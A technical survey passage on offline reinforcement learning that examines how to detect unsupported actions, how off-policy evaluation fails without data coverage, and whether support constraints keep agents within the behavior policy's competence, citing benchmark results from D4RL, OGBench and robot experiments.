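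Gulcehre and colleagues applied this test to Atari agents trained on datasets of different sizes. For each agent, they averaged max(Q − G, 0)² over 100 episodes, where G is the measured return. Double DQN, a version of Q-learning designed to reduce overestimation, overestimated more as the data shrank. Their own method, which estimates the behavior policy's values and picks the highest-valued action only at deployment, overestimated much less at every size. Yet the two methods' game scores were similar on the full data and differed only on smaller datasets, so a large overestimate alone is not enough to predict poor performance.

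The formula can also give a high error for an exact critic. If an action's return G is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the correct estimate is 50, but the average of max(50 − G, 0)² is 1,250. The average of the signed differences would be close to 0. Stopping runs too early creates a similar false alarm because the measured return omits later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, the first 100 steps contain only about 63% of the total value.

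Neither accurate nor low value estimates show that the agent's actions have support in the data. A critic can extrapolate correctly to unsupported actions, and methods such as CQL are designed to underestimate values.

### Behavior density at the policy's actions

A density test scores the policy's action in each logged state under a model of the behavior policy, so it needs no data beyond the log. Wu and colleagues ran this test on SPOT agents trained with penalty weights λ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Agents with a large λ took only high-density actions, while those with a small λ took more low-density ones, so the weight controls how strictly the policy keeps to the data. On Walker2d's medium dataset, training failed with the two smallest weights because they constrained the policy too loosely.

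Wu and colleagues measured constraint strength with the 5th percentile of the log-densities, which 95% of the policy's actions exceed. This can reveal failures that an average hides. In the earlier example of an actor with a log-density of −40 in 10% of states and 0 elsewhere, the average satisfied the constraint, but the 5th percentile is −40. If only 4% of states were bad, however, the 5th percentile would be 0. At that rate, an episode of 1,000 steps would contain about 40 unsupported actions, and one may be enough to make a robot fall.

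"Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares SPOT with imitation, BCQ, BEAR, PLAS and TD3+BC on the medium and medium-replay datasets. Each method's own setting, such as Φ in BCQ or the MMD limit in BEAR, was varied to produce agents with different constraint strengths. At equal constraint strength, SPOT generally had the highest score. BEAR satisfied only a loose constraint and performed poorly. Comparing methods at equal strength helps separate the quality of a constraint from how tightly it was set.

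But the density model used to evaluate all the agents was SPOT's own. SPOT trains its actor to score well under this model, so the actor may have learned actions whose density the model overestimates. The other agents weren't trained against it, so two agents with the same 5th percentile may differ in how closely they follow the data. A different kind of density model, fitted to separate data and not used to train any of the agents, would give a fairer comparison. The plots also leave out failed BEAR runs. On Walker2d's medium data, BEAR's average scores at its three settings were −0.2, 19.8 and −0.3.

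Even an independent detector would score the policy's actions only in logged states. The score would therefore omit any actions the agent takes if it drifts into unfamiliar states after deployment.

### Action norms and distances

A simpler check is the length, or norm, of the action vector, divided by the largest possible norm. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* compares logged actions with those that maximize a trained critic's estimates:

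| Actions | Hopper medium | Robot hand turning a pen | AntMaze umaze-diverse | AntMaze ultra-diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logged | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| highest-valued | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| highest-valued, with layer normalization | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The highest-valued actions were nearly always at the boundary of the allowed range, and layer normalization hardly changed this. The critics learned from SARSA targets, so their training never used a value estimate for an unlogged action. Extrapolation alone could therefore move the maximum to the boundary.

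The norm is a poor measure of support. A log may contain many full-torque actions, with norms near 1, but no example of the steering action that hits the obstacle, which has a norm of 0. The test also shows which actions a critic prefers, but a constrained actor may never take them.

A more specific check is the distance from the agent's action to the nearest logged action, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a short program for it. The search should cover only actions logged in similar states. Otherwise, a driving agent that reversed at a junction would look normal if some driver had once reversed in a parking lot.

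An and colleagues instead measured the squared distance between the policy's action and the action logged in the same state. On medium datasets, their ensemble methods chose from a wider range of actions than CQL and performed better, so moving further from mediocre data evidently did no harm here. EDAC scored 102 on Hopper, 66 on HalfCheetah and 93 on Walker2d, while CQL scored 62, 47 and 80.

This distance is misleading when the data have several modes. If half the drivers steer at −0.8 and half at +0.8, a policy that always steers at +0.8 has an average squared distance of 1.28. A policy that always steers at 0, into the obstacle, has 0.64, so it looks closer to the data. The nearest-neighbor distances are 0 and 0.8, which rank the policies correctly.

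### Ensemble spread

Measuring the spread of value estimates requires several critics but no simulator. It helps to compare the spread at the policy's actions with the spread at logged and random actions. Random actions are an easy test, however, because they may lie much farther from the data than the policy's actions do.

Critics with similar slopes can miss such actions, and An and colleagues prove a limit on how much these critics disagree. Suppose ten critics agree on a logged action with three dimensions, their slopes have length 1, and every pair of slopes has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. If the estimates are locally linear, the action can be moved by 0.5 in some direction while the standard deviation across the critics stays at or below about 0.03. The estimates may have changed by as much as 0.5, so all ten critics could overrate the new action with almost no disagreement.

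An actor trained to maximize the lowest of several critics' value estimates learns to prefer actions on which those critics agree. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the actor stays within the data than agreement among critics trained separately for the test. Even separately trained critics may share errors that come from the logged data.

### Value trends during training

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, decide when to stop training from trends in a critic's estimates, without testing the agent. They track the average estimate for logged actions during a CQL run. If the average rises and then falls, they treat the run as overfitting and choose the checkpoint at the peak, or sometimes the next one.

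This rule detects excessive caution. When CQL has lowered the estimates for other actions too far, logged actions have the highest values and the actor moves towards copying them. For a table of values and an actor that always chooses the highest-valued action, Kumar and colleagues prove that the average estimate can't fall in the next round while it is at or below the average logged reward divided by 1 − γ. With an average reward of 0.2 and γ = 0.99, a fall can begin only when the average estimate is above 20.

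They tested the rule on a real robot arm that had to pick up an object and place it elsewhere. The data were 200 attempts by a noisy program that succeeded 35% of the time. The chosen checkpoint succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, and three later checkpoints succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. With so few trials, the difference between 7 and 4 could easily be due to chance, but the decline fits the diagnosis.

The average can also rise when the critic fits the data badly and overestimates unlogged actions, so a rise is not a sign of safety. Kumar and colleagues therefore also check the Bellman error and CQL's penalty term, which compares estimates for high-valued actions with those for logged ones. If a larger network reduces either quantity without overfitting, the original network was too limited. Based on these checks, they used a larger policy network on two tasks with another robot, and the success rates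 rose from 0 of 12 to 9 of 12 and 8 of 12.

In a simulated task with many objects, the Bellman error was between 1 and 2. Over 30 steps, this could add up to a value error of 30 to 60, while the true values of any two policies could differ by at most 30. The checks are heuristics for CQL and BRAC, and the curves may mean something different for other algorithms.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) introduces SEEM, a measure that uses an eigenvalue to detect and predict when a feedback loop will make Q-value estimates diverge, though estimates can be badly wrong without diverging.

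### Why off-policy evaluation fails where support is missing

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that another policy collected. Someone with only logged data would want this estimate, but it is least reliable for policies whose actions fall outside that data.

Importance sampling weights each logged outcome by π(a|s)/β(a|s), the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the logging policy's, and multiplies these ratios over the steps of an episode. Suppose 1,000 logged decisions at a junction include 900 left turns, 100 right turns and no reversing. The new policy turns left half the time and reverses the other half. Each left turn gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, but the log has no examples of reversing to weight. The common self-normalized version divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate is the average reward for left turns, even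 if reversing always causes a crash.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) ranks how risky such estimates are using the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A low value indicates that a few examples dominate. In the junction example, however, it is 900, which looks excellent. The average weight is more informative here, because it should be about 1 but is 0.5, since half of the policy's actions are missing from the log.

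Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new critic for a fixed policy, using the policy's next action in each target. This avoids maximizing over actions but still relies on estimates for unlogged actions. In *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues used FQE to score 20 policies on each of 32 D4RL tasks. The scores' correlation with actual returns averaged 0.01 and was negative on 15 tasks. When they penalized estimates that exceeded those of logged actions, the average rose to 0.37 and the correlation was negative on four tasks. *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) reports that FQE diverged on D4RL data for Hopper and Walker2d.

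*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that FQE and learned models of the environment did best on most datasets in DOPE, a benchmark for off-policy evaluation, so these failures do not come from choosing an unusually weak evaluator. A learned model has the same basic problem, because it must predict the results of actions that the log does not contain.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that evaluation works much better for policies that stay near the data. For imitation and CRR, a method that encourages policies to stay near the data, the rank correlation between estimated and actual values was above 0.9 on most tasks. It was quite low for D4PG, a less constrained method, on the hardest locomotion tasks. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) varied coverage directly by mixing data from the evaluated policy with data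 from a very different one. Most of the methods it tested got worse as the evaluated policy's share of the data approached zero.

Confidence intervals do not solve this, because they usually depend on assumptions about the model. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that these intervals provide no principled way to tell when missing support has made an estimate unreliable. A correct ranking has limits too. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) describes a common measure, regret@k, as the gap between the best candidate policy and the best of the k highest-ranked, and this gap can be zero even if every candidate crashes.

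### Checks for someone who has only the log

1. **Set aside complete episodes before training.** Fit a density model and a nearest-neighbor score to the rest. Check how many held-out actions they flag, and whether they flag artificial OOD actions, including points between clusters of logged actions.
2. **Train an imitation policy.** Its scores provide a baseline for the later checks, and it can serve as a fallback.
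3. **Watch the value estimates during training.** If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, any estimate above 100 is wrong. Compare estimates for the policy's actions with those for logged actions. A large gap calls for closer inspection, though some gap is necessary for improvement. With CQL, save checkpoints around the peak in the average logged value.
4. **Score the trained policy's actions in held-out states.** Use models that played no part in its training. Inspect the lowest 5% and 1% of densities and the worst individual cases, and compare them with the imitation policy's.
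5. **Train new critics and compare their estimates for suspicious actions.** Disagreement is a reason to reject an action, but agreement is not enough to accept it.
6. **Use off-policy evaluation only on policies that pass these checks.** Use held-out episodes, because a policy's estimated value on its own training data tends to be too high. With importance sampling, check both the average weight and the effective sample size.
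7. **Tighten the constraint or keep the logged behavior wherever unsupported actions remain.** Finding out whether those actions are good requires new data, for instance from a small supervised trial.

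## Whether support constraints keep agents within their competence

A support constraint limits which actions an agent may take, but it doesn't directly limit how badly the agent may do. The behavior policy provides a minimum standard. An agent acts within its competence if its expected return V^π is at least as high as the behavior policy's, V^β, wherever it acts:

V^π(s) ≥ V^β(s) in every state s that the agent visits

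An agent can meet this standard while taking unsupported actions, as when a driver reverses because a truck blocks the junction. It can also fail to meet the standard while taking only supported actions.

Benchmarks report average returns rather than testing this condition in each state, so an agent that improves returns in most episodes but fails badly in a few can still look competent. Many comparisons also use an imitation policy's return in place of the behavior policy's own.

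### Scores on D4RL

Most established methods beat imitation on the locomotion tasks. In the comparison Mao and colleagues made for their 2024 method, SCAS, both TD3+BC and IQL beat imitation on all 12 datasets, and CQL on 11. The methods beat imitation less reliably on AntMaze. On its umaze-diverse dataset, imitation scored 57, TD3+BC 47 and CQL 10.

Imitation can be easier to beat than the behavior policy. Half of Hopper's medium-expert dataset comes from an expert that scores about 100. If the other half comes from a policy that scores about 56, as imitation of the medium data does, the dataset averages roughly 78. Imitation of the combined data scored only 52. MOPO, which penalizes uncertainty in a learned model of the environment, scored 61, so it beat imitation but probably not the dataset's average.

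BEAR, an early support constraint, scored lower than imitation in the table that Li and colleagues published with DOGE. It totaled 451 on 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 474 for imitation and 625 for BCQ. All three scores came from the original D4RL paper.

The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, who developed DOSER, covers more recent methods. The averages below are for nine locomotion datasets:

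| Family | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Policy constraints | 75 (TD3+BC) | 93 (A2PR) |
| Value penalties | 78 (CQL) | 91 (SVR) |
| Earlier diffusion-based methods | 76 (SfBC) | 89 (DTQL) |
| DOSER | 93 | 93 |

IQL's nine scores average 77, although the published table gives 83. Scores differ much more within each family than between the best methods, so the choice of family explains little of the variation in scores. DOSER leads A2PR, which favors the better actions within an estimated support, by only 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues averaged their own scores over four training runs and took the competitors' scores from other papers.

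Using scores borrowed from other papers can change the conclusion. On umaze-diverse, CQL scores 10 in Mao and colleagues' table, 43 in Li and colleagues' and 84 in Chae and colleagues'. Imitation scores 55 to 57, so whether CQL looks competent depends on the table. For IQL on data from a robot hand turning a pen, Wang and colleagues list 37 and Chae and colleagues list 77. Different code, settings or dataset versions may explain these gaps, which are larger than most of the improvements reported for new methods.

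### Scores on OGBench

*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL's tasks as saturated since 2024 and uses OGBench instead. Chae and colleagues report these average success rates on 50 of its tasks:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 3% |
| IQL | 23% |
| ReBRAC (Gaussian policy) | 31% |
| Flow Q-learning (2025) | 44% |
| Flow actor-critic (2026) | 60% |

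Flow actor-critic is Chae and colleagues' own method and uses the density penalty described earlier. Its lead over flow Q-learning falls from 17 points to 11 without one group of puzzles, where success rose from 30% to 100%. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, it did no better than several methods with Gaussian policies.

Beating imitation is a low standard on OGBench. The benchmark is designed for agents that must reach many different goals, so the logged behavior is probably not aimed at the task being tested. In the large humanoid maze, flow actor-critic succeeded in only 8% of runs but still beat imitation, which succeeded in 0.4%.

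Later results are higher on some tasks. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 68 on six OGBench tasks for its one-step policy, compared with 47 for flow Q-learning. Success rates still vary widely between similar tasks. On four tasks with the same two cubes, the method in *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) succeeded in 97%, 82%, 93% and 25% of runs.

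*Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) tested its agents before and after they practiced in the simulator, following offline training. Practice raised their average success rate over ten groups of tasks from 53% to 91%, and in one group from 12% to 94%. The method could therefore learn most of the tasks, which suggests that much of the shortfall after offline training came from missing experience.

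### Whether better detection gives better policies

Tumay and colleagues tested this by using the same five density models as detectors and as penalties in GORMPO. In their medical task, an agent had to lower the level of a heart pump while keeping the patient stable, and the reward measured stability. The continuous flow was the best detector, and the GORMPO agent that used it earned the highest reward of the five and made the fewest large changes to the pump level.

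The agreement did not hold for every goal. The agent with a normalizing flow was best at lowering the pump level once patients were stable. A competing method, GMB-TRPO, kept patients more stable than any GORMPO agent, but it changed the pump level often and did little to reduce support.

All the medical results come from a simulator in which a transformer network predicted each patient's response over six hours. If the network learned from records with the same gaps as the agents' log, its predictions are least reliable for the unusual pump levels that a detector should catch. Tumay and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the results can show about clinical safety.

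On the thinned-out D4RL datasets, the agents that combined these penalties with MOBILE had the following scores:

| Robot | MOBILE alone | With the best detector | Highest score with any detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 104 | 106 (autoencoder) | 106 |
| Walker2d | 116 | 118 (normalizing flow) | 118 |
| Hopper | 95 | 96 (normalizing flow) | 113 |

The best detector also produced the best agent on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but only by a point or two over most alternatives, with three runs each. A poor penalty could lower an agent's score far more than a good one raised it. On Walker2d, the continuous flow ranked in the middle as a detector, but its agent scored only 49, less than half of MOBILE's score without the flow.

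Hopper is the exception, where the diffusion model detected poorly but its agent did well, possibly because the model's penalty was high everywhere. GORMPO penalizes only simulated steps, so such a penalty may make the agent rely more on logged steps. But the agents with the autoencoder and the continuous flow matched the diffusion agent's score of 113, so extreme pessimism may not be necessary.

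The exception could also be due to chance. The normalizing flow's average and large spread are roughly what two runs at 113 and one at 60 would give, so one failed run out of three could account for the whole difference.

### How strict a constraint should be

Li and colleagues designed a test in which copying the log is not enough. They deleted the data from two small areas on the route to the goal in four AntMaze datasets, about a tenth of the total. The scores changed as follows:

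| Dataset | CQL | IQL | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium-play | 65 → 11 | 70 → 10 | 81 → 33 |
| medium-diverse | 54 → 9 | 75 → 8 | 78 → 40 |
| large-play | 19 → 0 | 44 → 1 | 48 → 22 |
| large-diverse | 32 → 0 | 46 → 5 | 36 → 15 |

DOGE, which allows unlogged actions close to the data, kept 45% of its total score. CQL and IQL kept about a tenth of theirs, and TD3+BC could not solve these mazes even with the full data. But DOGE's results varied widely, with standard deviations of about 30 points on the medium mazes, so some runs may have failed almost completely.

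Deleting an area removes states as well as actions, so this does not test action constraints alone. The task also favors generalization, because the robot can walk through the missing areas just as it walks elsewhere. As in the PRDC example, if one of these areas contained a pit, the data would not reveal it, and the more permissive agent would be more likely to fall in.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, provide further evidence for letting a policy depart somewhat from the logged actions. They trained critics separately and then compared ways of deriving a policy from them. Weighted imitation, which AWAC and IQL use, keeps the policy's actions within the convex hull of the logged ones. Following the critic's gradient with an imitation penalty, as TD3+BC does, lets the policy go somewhat beyond the hull. This second method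 did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking robot with varied exploratory data and an IQL critic, it scored 191 and weighted imitation scored 99.

Leaving the hull is only one possible reason for this advantage. When a few actions have much larger weights than the rest, weighted imitation learns from only a small part of the data. Park and colleagues found that this led to severe overfitting on a small dataset.

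Loosening a constraint too far brings back the value errors it was meant to prevent. When Mao and colleagues removed the SCAS penalty, the value estimates diverged early in training. SDC and OSR, two older methods that also train agents to return to familiar states, diverged when used without CQL's penalty on unlogged actions.

Wang and colleagues varied the weight of DOSER's penalty from 0.00001 to 1 on HalfCheetah. Narrow datasets needed a larger weight to prevent overestimation, while varied ones did better with a smaller weight. On a puzzle task, Chae and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the critic penalty when the constraint on the actor was weak, but was stable across different critic penalties when that constraint was strong enough.

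A strict penalty may also slow learning after deployment. On D4RL's robot-hand tasks, flow actor-critic did better than flow Q-learning after offline training but improved less during online training. Chae and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged the agent from exploring good actions near the edge of the sparse data.

No single level of strictness suits both logs with harmless gaps and logs with dangerous ones. Narrow data generally require a stricter constraint, but DOGE's test shows that the agent sometimes needs the missing actions.

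### Supported actions that lead to unfamiliar states

Even a perfect action constraint can't guarantee that an agent stays in familiar states. Suppose that at each step a gust of wind has a 0.1% chance of pushing a robot into a state unlike any in the log, where the constraint gives no guidance. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one such push is 63%, even if the log supports every action the robot takes.

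Mao and colleagues compared 50,000 states visited by each of several trained agents with states from HalfCheetah's medium-expert data. CQL and TD3+BC often reached states outside the data, many with extremely low values, while the SCAS agent stayed almost entirely within it. The comparison used a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances between states. It also doesn't show whether supported or unsupported actions led the agents to states outside the data.

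SCAS trains its actor to recover. It adds noise to a logged state s to create an unfamiliar state ŝ, and a learned model M predicts where the actor's action would lead from there. The actor's penalty is

exp(α(V(s') − V(s))) × ‖M(ŝ,π(ŝ)) − s'‖²

where s' is the logged state that followed s. The penalty pulls the agent back to the data, and the weight favors valuable states. With α = 5, a next state worth 0.5 more than the current one gets about 12 times the weight of one with the same value as the current state. When Mao and colleagues added noise to the agents' actions during testing, SCAS lost less performance than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC.

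The correction depends on the learned model, which was trained on little data about unfamiliar states. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) replaces the specific target s' with a bonus for actions whose predicted next state has a high density in the logged data. The bonus stops growing above a threshold, so the agent gets no extra bonus for seeking out the most common states. The method, DASP, still has to predict the next state.

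They tested agents trained on medium data by pushing the simulated robots off course. These are the scores without pushes and with the largest ones:

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 67 → 35 | 105 → 82 | 102 → 72 |
| OSR | 67 → 51 | 106 → 95 | 102 → 89 |
| DASP | 70 → 55 | 109 → 90 | 109 → 89 |

OSR and DASP, which both train the agent to return to familiar states, lost less than RORL, which is designed for robustness but lacks such training. They still lost 10% to 24% of their scores. The test does not include the behavior policy, which the same pushes would also have disturbed, so it measures robustness rather than competence as defined above.

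### Errors in the states an agent visits

Park and colleagues studied how much failure comes from states encountered during deployment. They trained IQL agents on six D4RL tasks, then continued training them online. Throughout this online training, they measured the squared distance between each agent's action and an expert's in three sets of states: those in the training data, logged states held out from training, and those the agent itself visited.

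In many tasks, practice reduced the error in the visited states, while the errors in both sets of logged states stayed flat. The error in visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn good policies for the states in the training data, and that performance often depends mainly on how well those policies generalize to new states.

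This evidence has limits. Online practice supplies data from the states the agent visits, so errors in those states should fall first. An error that stays flat may still be large. The measure, like other distances between actions, also counts an equally good alternative action as a mistake.

Two further experiments support the conclusion. Park and colleagues collected datasets from experts with different amounts of added noise. Noisier data contained worse actions but covered more states, and they generally produced better agents. The researchers also improved IQL agents without retraining them, by shifting each action during deployment:

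a ← a + η∇Q(s,a)

Here ∇Q(s,a) is the direction in which the critic's estimate rises fastest, and η is the step size. Adding this step helped on many of the eight tasks tested. This is surprising because an actor also finds overestimated actions by following the critic's gradient. A short step may stay close enough to the data for the critic to remain accurate. An action constraint that always ruled out such steps would prevent these gains.

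### Supported actions that are bad

A support constraint can allow an agent to do much worse than the behavior policy, even in a familiar state. Suppose 95% of the logged actions in a state are worth 50 and 5% are worth 0, so the behavior policy averages 47.5. A constraint that allows any action the behavior policy takes at least 1% of the time also allows a policy that always takes the worthless action. The agent then depends on the critic to avoid that action, and the critic can overestimate the action's value if the few logged examples happened to turn out well.

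SPIBB addresses competence more directly, because it falls back on the behavior policy where data are scarce. A density threshold has no such fallback.

### Choosing the strictness without access to the task

Many published scores depend on information that an offline agent would not have. According to Mao and colleagues, four of the nine methods in their comparison (CQL, MOPO, SDC and OSR) use settings tuned for each dataset. Tumay and colleagues chose GORMPO's penalty weight using 100 episodes in the simulator. Doing the same in a hospital would mean trying different levels of caution on patients.

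Changing the weight can affect scores as much as changing the method. On Walker2d's medium data, DASP scored 109 with a weight of 0.05 and 100 with 0.1, while on HalfCheetah and Hopper it did best with 0.1. Jiang and colleagues chose the best weight for each robot using test scores, which a user with only the Walker2d log would not have had.

Selecting checkpoints in the simulator creates a similar problem. *Retimed Bellman Flows* reports the best checkpoint of each training run, whereas Chae and colleagues report the final one. If ten checkpoints are equally good but each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be about 7.7 points too high on average, just as the highest of ten noisy value estimates tends to be too high.

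Some methods need less tuning. SCAS uses the same settings on every dataset and scores a total of 810 on 12 locomotion datasets and 411 on AntMaze, compared with 719 and 392 for IQL. *Retimed Bellman Flows* tunes on one task in each group and applies the settings to the rest, which is less work than tuning on every task but still requires a simulator.

Tests on real robots are more convincing when the researchers choose the settings without trial runs. In the robot-arm experiment described earlier, the CQL checkpoint that Kumar and colleagues chose from training curves succeeded in 7 of 9 trials. The program that collected the data succeeded 35% of the time, and an agent no better than that would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding in at least 7. This is direct evidence of competence on average, although it comes from a value penalty on a single task. Nine trials are also too few to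 rule out rare but serious failures, since an agent that fails seriously in 10% of trials would have a 39% chance of completing nine without a serious failure.
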